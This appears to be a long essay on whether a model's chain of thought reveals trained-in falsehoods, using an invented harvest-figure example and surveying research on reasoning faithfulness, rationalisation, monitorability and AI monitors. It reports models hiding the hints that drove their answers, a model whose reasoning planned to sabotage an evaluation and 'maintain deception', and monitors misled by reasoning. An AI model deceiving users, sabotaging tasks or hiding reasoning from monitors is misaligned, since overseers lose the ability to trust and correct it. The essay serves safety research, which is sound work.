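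The comparison with groups depends much less on what happens inside the model. If millions of people ask the same chatbot about the harvest and get the official figure, they can't correct one another by comparing answers. They could still work out the truth if the chatbot always added 6 million tonnes and everyone knew it, but not if it distorted the figure differently for different users. Some of them will also publish what it told them, and developers may use that text to pretrain later models. Those models would be like Lysenko's students, who repeated the falsehood sincerely because nobody had taught them anything else.

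## What the chain of thought shows when the answer is false

Many models write out their reasoning. If a model gives the official harvest figure, a reader could check its chain of thought to see whether the reasoning contradicts that figure, provided the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

### What faithfulness means

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats faithfulness as the degree to which the written steps match the process the model used. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they usually count a consideration as having helped produce an answer if the model would have answered differently without it.

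People often confuse faithfulness with other qualities that a faithful chain of thought can lack.

| Quality | What it requires | A faithful chain of thought that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The steps and the answer are right | The model misremembers the harvest as 41 million tonnes, writes that down and uses it |
| Plausibility | A reader finds the steps convincing | The model guesses 15 million because it is a round number, and says so |
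| Completeness | The text includes every step | The model divides the harvest by the population without writing out the working |

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it omits a consideration that changed the answer. For example, a model might copy an answer from a leaked answer key and then write a correct and convincing proof of it without mentioning the key, even though the proof isn't why it gave that answer.

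### Three routes to the official figure

Suppose the model in the harvest example learned the true figure, 14 million tonnes, before a developer rewarded it for giving the official figure, 20 million. A user asks how big the harvest was. The three invented chains of thought below all lead to the answer 20 million.

A candid chain of thought states the true figure and the rule against saying it:

> The district records add up to 14 million tonnes. I'm not supposed to say that, because the official figure is 20 million. I'll answer 20 million.

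Anyone who reads the chain of thought will see that this model worked out the truth and then lied about it. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) require more than a contradiction between reasoning and answer to count a response as deceptive, since the model may have made a mistake or changed its mind. They also require evidence that the model misled someone deliberately, which the second sentence of this example provides.

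A rationalising chain of thought argues its way to the official figure:

> The district records add up to 14 million tonnes, but farmers under-report to avoid tax. The ministry has better information than the districts, and the rains were good. The most reliable figure is 20 million.

For this to be right, farmers must have hidden 6 million tonnes, or 30 percent of the crop, and the model has no evidence that they did. The model may have weighed the evidence this badly, or it may have settled on the official figure first and written an argument to fit. The text would be the same in both cases. A reader who knows little about farming might find the argument convincing, and would then be worse off than if the model had shown no reasoning.

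A silent chain of thought never mentions the conflict:

> The user wants the size of the national harvest. The ministry's figure is 20 million tonnes. I should give the figure with its unit.

This model may believe the official figure, may have learned a stock reply, or may still retain the true figure without using it here. A reader can't tell which from the text and would need other evidence, such as a truthfulness probe or the model's answer to the question about how many wagons the harvest will fill.

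### The hint test

To find out how often chains of thought leave out something that mattered, researchers plant a consideration themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favors a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
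4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Faithfulness rate = switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If hints change 40 out of 100 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25 percent. The other 60 answers don't count because the hints didn't change them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed what models said, while the models' explanations never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 percent of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful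 chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

Another of Chen's results is closer to training a model to say acceptable but untrue things. When reinforcement learning rewarded a model for using hints, the model used them more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

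| What the hint told the model | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag beside the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the judging was more lenient. Even on Young's data, the average was 69.7 percent by one method and 82.6 percent by another. Comparisons within a study are therefore more useful than the rates themselves.

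The professor's hint is the most similar to a palatable falsehood, because following it means agreeing with someone. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a search for words such as "professor" and "expert" found at least one in 97.6 percent of the cases where models followed this hint. But the judge behind the table, which looked for signs that the model relied on the hint, found them in 53.9 percent. In many cases, the model apparently mentioned the professor and then argued for his answer on other grounds, much like the rationalising chain of thought. This is uncertain, because Young's classification methods hardly agreed with one another about this hint.

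Across all the hints, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and mentioned it in neither in 11.8 percent. Young calls this gap suppression, which may be too strong because the questions asked only for a choice of option, and short answers naturally leave things out. Still, people who see only the answer miss most of what the reasoning reveals, as with the topics that DeepSeek-R1 discussed in its reasoning but left out of its answers.

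The hint test doesn't work directly on a falsehood that a model learned in training, because the experimenter can't remove training from the prompt. The experimenter could instead reward one copy of a model for saying that the harvest was 20 million tonnes and another for saying 10 million, then give both the same district records. If the first copy argued that farmers under-report their harvests and the second that they exaggerate them, the reward would explain the copies' conclusions better than the records do.

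### When a model has to show its working

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but it may need to write out the steps of a complex one. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag. The complex hint gave a rule, usually arithmetic, that the model had to work through to get the wrong answer. The test used only science questions that each model could usually answer correctly.

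When given simple hints toward wrong answers, GPT-5.5 chose those answers without mentioning the hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose them with no hint. With complex hints, the difference fell to 5 points, and most of the other models also came close to their no-hint rates. The experiment doesn't show whether the models couldn't solve the complex hints silently or were less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it.

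A model can repeat the false claim that the harvest was 20 million tonnes without any reasoning, so its chain of thought can easily omit the conflict with the truth. Inventing consistent false figures for exports, railways and bread prices would take more reasoning, and more of it would probably appear in the chain of thought. Official lines are usually short and simple, so reading the chain of thought may not reveal that a model is knowingly repeating a false one.

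Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have solved the hint without writing out their reasoning. This is encouraging, but the behavior may only be a habit from training, and further training could remove it.

Researchers found that OLMo-3's chain of thought became less open about following hints as training progressed. The model's developer publishes versions from several stages of training, and the researchers gave each version the same 100 questions with simple hints. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often found the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hint, and described itself giving in. The next stage trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers, as RLHF does. Afterwards it followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a justification for the hinted answer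 and present it as its own insight. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not restore the earlier openness.

OLMo-3's reasoning therefore became less candid and more rationalising, although nobody was trying to teach it a falsehood. The evidence comes from one family of models, so others may develop differently. The description of how the reasoning changed is based on reading transcripts.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

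A rationalising chain of thought is less alarming if the model has already chosen its answer and the argument changes nothing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this in three small open models. They called an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They then trained probes on the models' activations, using only cases where the chain of thought didn't mention the hint.

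A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted motivated answers about as well as GPT-5-nano detected them by reading the whole chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen and Gemma models, probes also identified the hinted option from the activations at the end of the reasoning more than 86 percent of the time.

The early prediction suggests that the model often chooses an answer before arguing for it. But models probably follow hints more readily on questions that are hard for them, so a probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty instead. The hinted option was also easy to identify from the activations when the model had rejected it, so finding a hint there doesn't prove that the model used it.

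Dishonest decisions can also follow reasoning that looks fair. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. They cut off the reasoning of Google's Gemma 27B before it revealed the decision, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict what Gemma would recommend. Gemini correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest recommendations but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

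Gemini detected 53 percent of the deceptive recommendations and wrongly predicted deception in only about 3 percent of the honest cases. Because half of the sample was deceptive, its predictions of deception were right about 95 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues compare the 53 percent to chance, which understates how well Gemini could identify deception.

The same study found that reasoning made models more likely to recommend honesty, and that longer reasoning had a larger effect. But Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason first increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The models in Yuan's study advised someone else on whether to be honest, while many of those in Liang's were assistants with a product or service to recommend, so reasoning could help them find a better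 pitch.

### Models that argue for what training rewarded

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce rationalisation comes from *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025). Howe and Carroll use the psychologists' term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning that works towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. Motivated reasoning is different from unfaithfulness, because a model could weigh evidence unfairly and accurately report how it did so. Its chain of thought would then be both faithful and motivated.

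The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B to reason before answering. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests and each of the others for always recommending one kind of choice: the safe option, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Apart from requiring a certain format, they did not reward or penalise the reasoning, so any change in it was a side effect of rewarding the answers.

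The researchers then gave each model written principles that required the opposite of what it had been trained to do. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and distorted them more. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs was given principles favouring long-term benefit, but it still recommended taking the smaller reward now, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". The models rationalised like this whether training had favoured caution or risk.

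A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose steadily over training. To check the ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 examples and was within one point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them.

The reasoning also misled a small model, the original Llama 3 8B, when it was used to check for violations. Over training, it became more common in all five settings for this monitor to flag a violation when shown only the answer but approve the same answer after reading the reasoning. When Gemini was the monitor, there were never more than two such cases out of about 60. A capable monitor can therefore avoid being misled by this kind of argument, at least when a much weaker model wrote it. Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheaper and faster.

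The main experiment made rationalising easy, because in four of the five settings the prompt asked the model what it thought was right before taking it through the principles. Stricter instructions improved compliance, but in most settings it still fell over training. The researchers also ran each experiment only once. Most importantly, the models learned preferences and harmful compliance rather than false facts. The same process could plausibly happen with the harvest figure, with the district records in place of the principles, but this experiment doesn't test that.

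Political identity can bias models without further training. Saloni Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models told to adopt a political identity judged evidence in a partisan way, much as people do. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing a neutral social media user generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but playing a left-leaning or right-leaning user made their endorsements more polarised. A model may reason normally once it stops playing a partisan, but training could make the role permanent.

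### A model that wrote down its deception

The lecture *Reading the thoughts of AIs* describes a real example of candid reasoning from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers instructed a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had trained to be honest with users to pursue a hidden goal, and it sometimes did. In one case, a user asked the model to tidy up some code and evaluate a set of responses. The model planned to sabotage the evaluation, and its chain of thought included the words "We must not reveal sabotage to user. We must maintain deception".

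The model deceived the user despite its honesty training, but it hadn't learned to hide the deception in its reasoning. It could still distinguish what it was doing from what it was supposed to say, and a person reading the chain of thought could see both.

A model that has learned an official falsehood would probably reveal less in its chain of thought than this one did, for two reasons. First, this model was given its hidden goal in its instructions, so it could easily repeat the goal while planning. A model that raters rewarded for saying "20 million" may have no explicit rule to repeat, only a tendency to give that answer. Second, its reasoning may be hard to read. The lecture shows passages from the OpenAI model full of phrases such as "disclaim disclaim vantage", along with private-sounding terms such as "watchers" for human overseers. A chain of thought that stated the true harvest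 figure in such language could still be of little use to a reader.

### Which patterns count as impaired reasoning

When a model's chain of thought states the truth but its answer is false, this is evidence of dishonesty, not of impaired reasoning. For example, a model that writes down the true harvest figure and then gives the official one could still plan grain imports correctly if someone asked it to and let it use the true figure.

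If a model writes no reasoning before a false answer, that alone doesn't show whether its reasoning has become worse. The wagon question could show whether the model still uses the true figure, but a model that calculates correctly from a false figure isn't reasoning badly either. The missing reasoning would be a sign of impairment only if the model had also stopped reasoning about other questions, as Naseh and colleagues' model sometimes did with science questions after learning censored replies about Taiwan.

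Rationalising is the pattern that would count as impaired reasoning, provided that the argument determines the answer. The model would then be accepting weaker evidence for a welcome conclusion than for an unwelcome one, even if its chain of thought was a faithful record of this. If the model had chosen the official figure before writing the argument, the argument would be a false account of reasoning that might otherwise be sound. The argument could still do harm if the model later relied on the claim that farmers hide 30 percent of their crops.

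A version of Kahan's experiment could show how broadly training on the harvest figure harmed the model's reasoning. Half of the experiment would use grain records, and the other half would use a factory's bicycle records. If the model dismissed both sets of records, the training would have made it worse at weighing evidence in general.

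## Keeping the chain of thought free of training for acceptability

Raters who score a model's reasoning as well as its answer may penalise it for writing down the true harvest figure. A developer could avoid this by showing raters only the answer. The model would then not be penalised for writing that the harvest was 14 million tonnes and reasoning from that figure, even if it had to say 20 million at the end. Supporters of this approach hope that the model will keep reasoning accurately, and that anyone who reads the chain of thought will see where the answer departs from it.

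OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), published when it released o1, its first reasoning model. The company said it might later want to check the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating a user. The check would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI wrote that "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also decided to show users a summary instead of the raw text, partly for competitive advantage and partly because it didn't want users to see an unaligned chain of thought.

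In the same announcement, OpenAI also said that it had integrated its policies into o1's chain of thought. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. This training is compatible with the first statement if OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules but did not penalise what it wrote about them. Such a model could still write down both the true harvest and the rule against stating it.

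The idea gained wider support in 2025 with *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They point out that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the outcome, so the chain of thought can contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in its answer. They call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile. They recommend that developers measure how easily people can monitor a model through its reasoning, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version if later training makes monitoring harder.

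### Separating the reasoner from the speaker

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has proposed going further by using two models. The first reasons and reaches a conclusion, and the second reads that reasoning and writes the answer the user sees. Only the second model is trained in tact, tone and acceptability. People have called the first model "Shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and more recently "Mind". They call the second "Face".

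In the harvest example, the reasoner would infer that the country is a million tonnes short, and the speaker would output 20 million. Rewarding that output would change only the speaker's weights. Using two models of the same size would at most roughly double the computation, and the speaker could probably be smaller because its task is easier.

The developer would need to give the reasoner its own reward, based on accuracy. If the reasoner shared in the reward when raters liked the speaker's answer, it would learn to hand over conclusions that were easy for the speaker to present, such as "20 million" instead of "14 million, but don't say so".

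Separation also leaves the developer with a speaker trained to misreport what it reads. *Knowingly Wrong* found that models trained to deny facts they retained became misaligned on other subjects. The speaker might too, and could then misreport the reasoner's sound medical advice. Separation therefore works best if the speaker is trained only to be tactful, which means the developer no longer trains it to say false things.

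### Whether the reasoning happens in the text

Leaving the chain of thought ungraded does little good if the model reasons somewhere else. Korbak and colleagues give a technical reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text. Most current models are Transformers, which process each piece of text up through a stack of layers. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes something down and then reads it. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

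This applies only to difficult tasks, which fits Dhoot and colleagues' results with simple and complex hints. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from a tendency to do so, and they consider monitoring less robust when it relies on the tendency. Reading the chain of thought is therefore more useful for checking a national grain plan than for checking a slogan, and a false plan would do more harm.

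New designs could weaken the link between a model's text and its reasoning. OpenAI used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A looped Transformer runs the same layers more than once before writing the next piece of text, so it can do more steps without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI researcher, to lead work on an industry standard.

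Models are also getting better at reasoning silently for other reasons. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models could solve more problems without a chain of thought when pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Developers want models that predict text well, so they are unlikely to avoid the effect of better pretraining.

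### Whether ungraded reasoning stays candid

Training on the answer can change the chain of thought even if graders never see it. This effect, called spillover, can happen because reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded response more likely, including the reasoning before the answer.

Suppose a model reasons candidly about the harvest in half its chains of thought and rationalises the official figure in the other half. It gives the official figure after 40 percent of the candid chains of thought and 90 percent of the rationalising ones. The developer rewards responses that give the official figure, then trains the model to imitate them.

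| | Candid | Rationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chains of thought at the start | 50% | 50% |
| How often the official figure follows | 40% | 90% |
| Share of rewarded responses, first round | 31% | 69% |
| Share of rewarded responses, second round | 16% | 84% |

If the percentages in the second row stay the same, most of the candid reasoning disappears after two rounds, even though nobody graded it. The model could instead learn to give the official figure after candid reasoning, which would preserve that reasoning. A model that states the rule in its reasoning gives the official figure nearly every time, so the reward does not favour rationalising over candour. A developer who insists on a constrained answer may therefore do less damage to the model's reasoning by stating the constraint openly than by leaving the model to infer it from rewards.

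Korbak and colleagues describe another way training can affect the chain of thought. A model usually writes its reasoning and its answer with the same weights, so training that makes the answers sound agreeable may make the reasoning sound agreeable too. Using separate weights for the reasoning and the answer is meant to prevent this.

Some evidence suggests that spillover happens in practice. The reasoning of Howe and Carroll's models became more slanted even though the rewards ignored its content, and OLMo-3 became less open about using hints. Neither experiment involved political falsehoods, so the size of the effect for them is unknown.

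A developer may also grade the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI has stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, but such a rule works only if the software enforces it correctly. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for letting its training act on the chain of thought more than once. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading its models' reasoning, so preserving that reasoning was not a top priority.

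OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would be a sensible place to record what the graders could see and how the developer checked this.

OpenAI's findings have become less encouraging over time. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' weak control over their reasoning as reassuring. But by September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had better control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down incriminating information.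 OpenAI concluded that Astra had become harder to monitor.

The company stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It still calls preserving the chain of thought a core goal. But Pachocki's group expects models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent, partly because reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve a model's control of its reasoning. The group measured this control and the ability to reason without writing the reasoning out, which only imperfectly indicate how well a monitor would work.

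Developers can regain some openness by using a smaller model and letting it think for longer. OpenAI found that this could match a larger model on low effort while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

#### Rewarding informative reasoning

Some researchers think developers should train the chain of thought deliberately instead of leaving it alone. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The method uses no monitor, so the model is not trained to satisfy one.

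They tested the training on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and all three improved. With other models, the training made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the reasoning.

This should help with models that write irrelevant reasoning, but it is less clear that it would help with acceptable falsehoods. An argument that farmers under-report their harvests makes the answer "20 million" easy to predict, so it is informative even though it isn't the model's real reason. And if the model gives the official figure every time someone asks about the harvest, its reasoning can't reduce uncertainty about the answer, so the reward would be zero whatever it wrote. A developer would need questions to which the model's answers vary, and some other way to check that the stated reasons are the real ones.

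### Whether anyone reads it

Candid reasoning helps only if it is checked, and no company could pay people to read it all, so developers use other models as monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses in which the model can operate tools. OpenAI is mainly looking for unsafe actions, and a monitor designed to detect sabotage would not necessarily flag a false harvest figure.

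Because false statements are rare, a monitor for them could also produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 contradict what it wrote in its reasoning. A monitor that catches 60 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest would produce 600 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alert in nine would be correct. The developer could raise that share by searching only conversations about subjects where it suspects a problem.

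Reading a model's chain of thought can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when given only a record of actions, and 51 percent when also given the full chain of thought.

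OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the difference may be less dramatic than it looks. The institute warned that models from the same family can share blind spots. Exame mentions other tests in which problems showed up in the reasoning but not in the actions. Howe and Carroll's much stronger monitor was hardly ever misled, but here a newer version of the same model was apparently not strong enough. A cautious developer could run two checks, one of which never sees the reasoning. For the harvest, that check would compare the answer with the district records.

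Users mostly can't read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary, and whoever trains the model that writes the summaries can train it for acceptability too. Companies also have a newer reason to withhold the raw text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues that protecting exact reasoning traces matters for cyber safety, because outsiders can use a model's output to train their own models.

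Outside inspectors are a possible compromise. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's task does not include studying the effects of an official falsehood, though it could ask much the same questions about one.

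### When the reasoning embarrasses the developer

A chain of thought that reads "I'm not supposed to say that" would look terrible if quoted in a newspaper or a courtroom. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to train candour away as the reasoning becomes more candid. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems, but showing them the reasoning would also put the company under pressure to make it look safe.

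DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought may have been trained for acceptability. Users can see R1's reasoning, so DeepSeek had a motive to keep unacceptable statements out of it as well as out of the answers. Such training could explain why R1 often writes no reasoning before a stock political reply, but so could training on short replies.

American purchasing rules could create similar pressure. The General Services Administration requires a summary of a model's recorded steps, which could help an agency spot a false answer. But if officials complained that the steps were ideological, a contractor might train the model to write blander ones. An agency that wants to know how a model reached an answer should therefore say that it will judge the neutrality of the answer but not of the steps.

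Hiding the reasoning reduces the pressure, but then the public has to trust the company to act on what it finds. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised this objection to Kokotajlo's proposal. He argued that large AI companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results, so he doubted that keeping safety training away from the reasoning would achieve much. He said he had very low confidence in this, and he later revised his view after discussing it with Kokotajlo.

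His objection is stronger for official falsehoods than for sabotage. A company wants to know if its model sabotages code, because sabotage costs it money. But if the model repeats a falsehood that keeps a government happy, the company may prefer to have no written record of it.

### Users still get the false answer

Even if all of this works, and the model reasons accurately about the harvest in a candid chain of thought that someone at the company reads, the user is still told, falsely, that the harvest was 20 million tonnes. The quality of the hidden reasoning makes no difference to that user. Keeping it candid may even make the developer more comfortable with the arrangement, because the developer gets a model that is both capable and obedient.

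The usual reply is that people can find and correct a conflict that appears in the text, but may never notice a falsehood that the model has come to believe. This is a good reply when the developers did not intend the falsehood. The developers of a chatbot that hedges about whether men are taller than women probably never wanted it to hedge. If its chain of thought included the sentence "Men are taller, but answers about sex differences get low scores," they could find the careless ratings and fix them within days. Without that sentence, they might blame a gap in the model's knowledge and train it on height tables, which would not help.

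The reply is weaker when the developer trains in the falsehood deliberately. A developer that rewards the official harvest figure because a ministry demanded it already knows the figure is false, so it learns nothing from a chain of thought that contradicts the figure. Candid reasoning would then mainly help outsiders, such as auditors, courts or a later government, and only if the developer kept the records and gave them access.

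Accurate reasoning has some value even when nobody corrects the answer, because models increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. A model that repeats the official figure in public but still reasons from 14 million tonnes could order enough imports for people to have bread, which a model that had learned to believe the official figure could not do.

### Alternatives to a false answer

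A developer under pressure can often meet some of the demands without rewarding a false statement. In the harvest example, the answers below would all be true.

| Approach | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State the truth tactfully | "It was about 14 million tonnes, well below the ministry's first announcement." | The ministry will still object |
| Attribute the official view | "The ministry puts it at 20 million tonnes." | Users may think the model agrees |
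| Decline openly | "I'm not able to give a figure for the harvest." | Users don't learn the figure |

Tact is enough when people object to how a model says something. A model can tell a Trump supporter that Biden won in 2020 without insulting them, or say that men are taller on average while adding that many women are taller than many men. The developer has to reward tone separately from factual accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained only to sound warmer also made more factual errors, so the developer should test accuracy before and after training for tone.

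Attributing a claim to its official source suits a developer who cannot contradict that claim, and it doesn't conflict with the model's beliefs. But it can mislead by omission, and it fails when the user asks a follow-up question. If the trade ministry asks how much grain it can export, citing the official figure doesn't answer the question. The model could give the ministry what it needs by saying that the official figure implies a surplus of 5 million tonnes and that the district records imply a shortage of 1 million. If the developer forbids mentioning the shortage, the model should decline to advise on exports.

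When a model openly refuses, the user learns that a restriction exists and knows to look elsewhere. An answer of "I don't know" would not reveal the restriction, and it would be false if the model did know. Training a model to refuse has its own risk, since the safety tax was largest when models learned to refuse after very little thought. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the model reason at normal length before it declines. Refusing too often also makes a product useless, and China's standard allows refusals only for a narrow range of questions.

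Telling the truth tactfully is the best default because the model then has nothing to hide in its reasoning. If the model is allowed to mention contrary evidence, attributing a claim to its source is better than refusing to answer. Otherwise an honest refusal is probably better, because an official figure given alone will mislead people who don't notice the words "the ministry puts it at".

### Advice that rival sides can check

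Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, described the potential value of truthful models in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. His main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, when local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. Shulman thinks an honest AI adviser could have told senior leaders what was likely happening and protected local officials from blame for reporting it, since they would only have been following advice that everyone trusted. The same reasoning applies to a district official who has to report a poor harvest.

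The hard part is getting people to trust a model's advice. Shulman noted that someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI would have good reason to doubt ChatGPT's advice if it favored OpenAI. People on each political side might also distrust a model built by the other side. One of his answers is that each side could consult its own model. A Republican suspicious of vaccines might dismiss a liberal company's model, but would find it harder to dismiss a conservative-built model that gave the same facts. He also thinks developers could make AI systems easier to inspect than human advisers, so that opponents could verify how a system works.

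This only works if neither side trains its model to say what its supporters want to hear. A conservative model that denied Biden's victory and a progressive one that denied the height difference would each be unable to persuade anyone outside its own side, even on subjects where it was right. That gives developers a selfish reason to avoid training models to say agreeable falsehoods, though perhaps a weak one if most customers never compare models.

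Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that many people would ignore even an adviser with an excellent record. Shulman replied that people who already hold power would have their own reasons to want good advice. For example, a government that publishes false harvest figures still needs to know how much grain it has.

Agreement between rival models is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same text. Models trained on the ministry's bulletins might all agree on 20 million tonnes, whoever built them. Each side would need to check some answers against evidence from outside the ministry, such as how many railway wagons the harvest filled.
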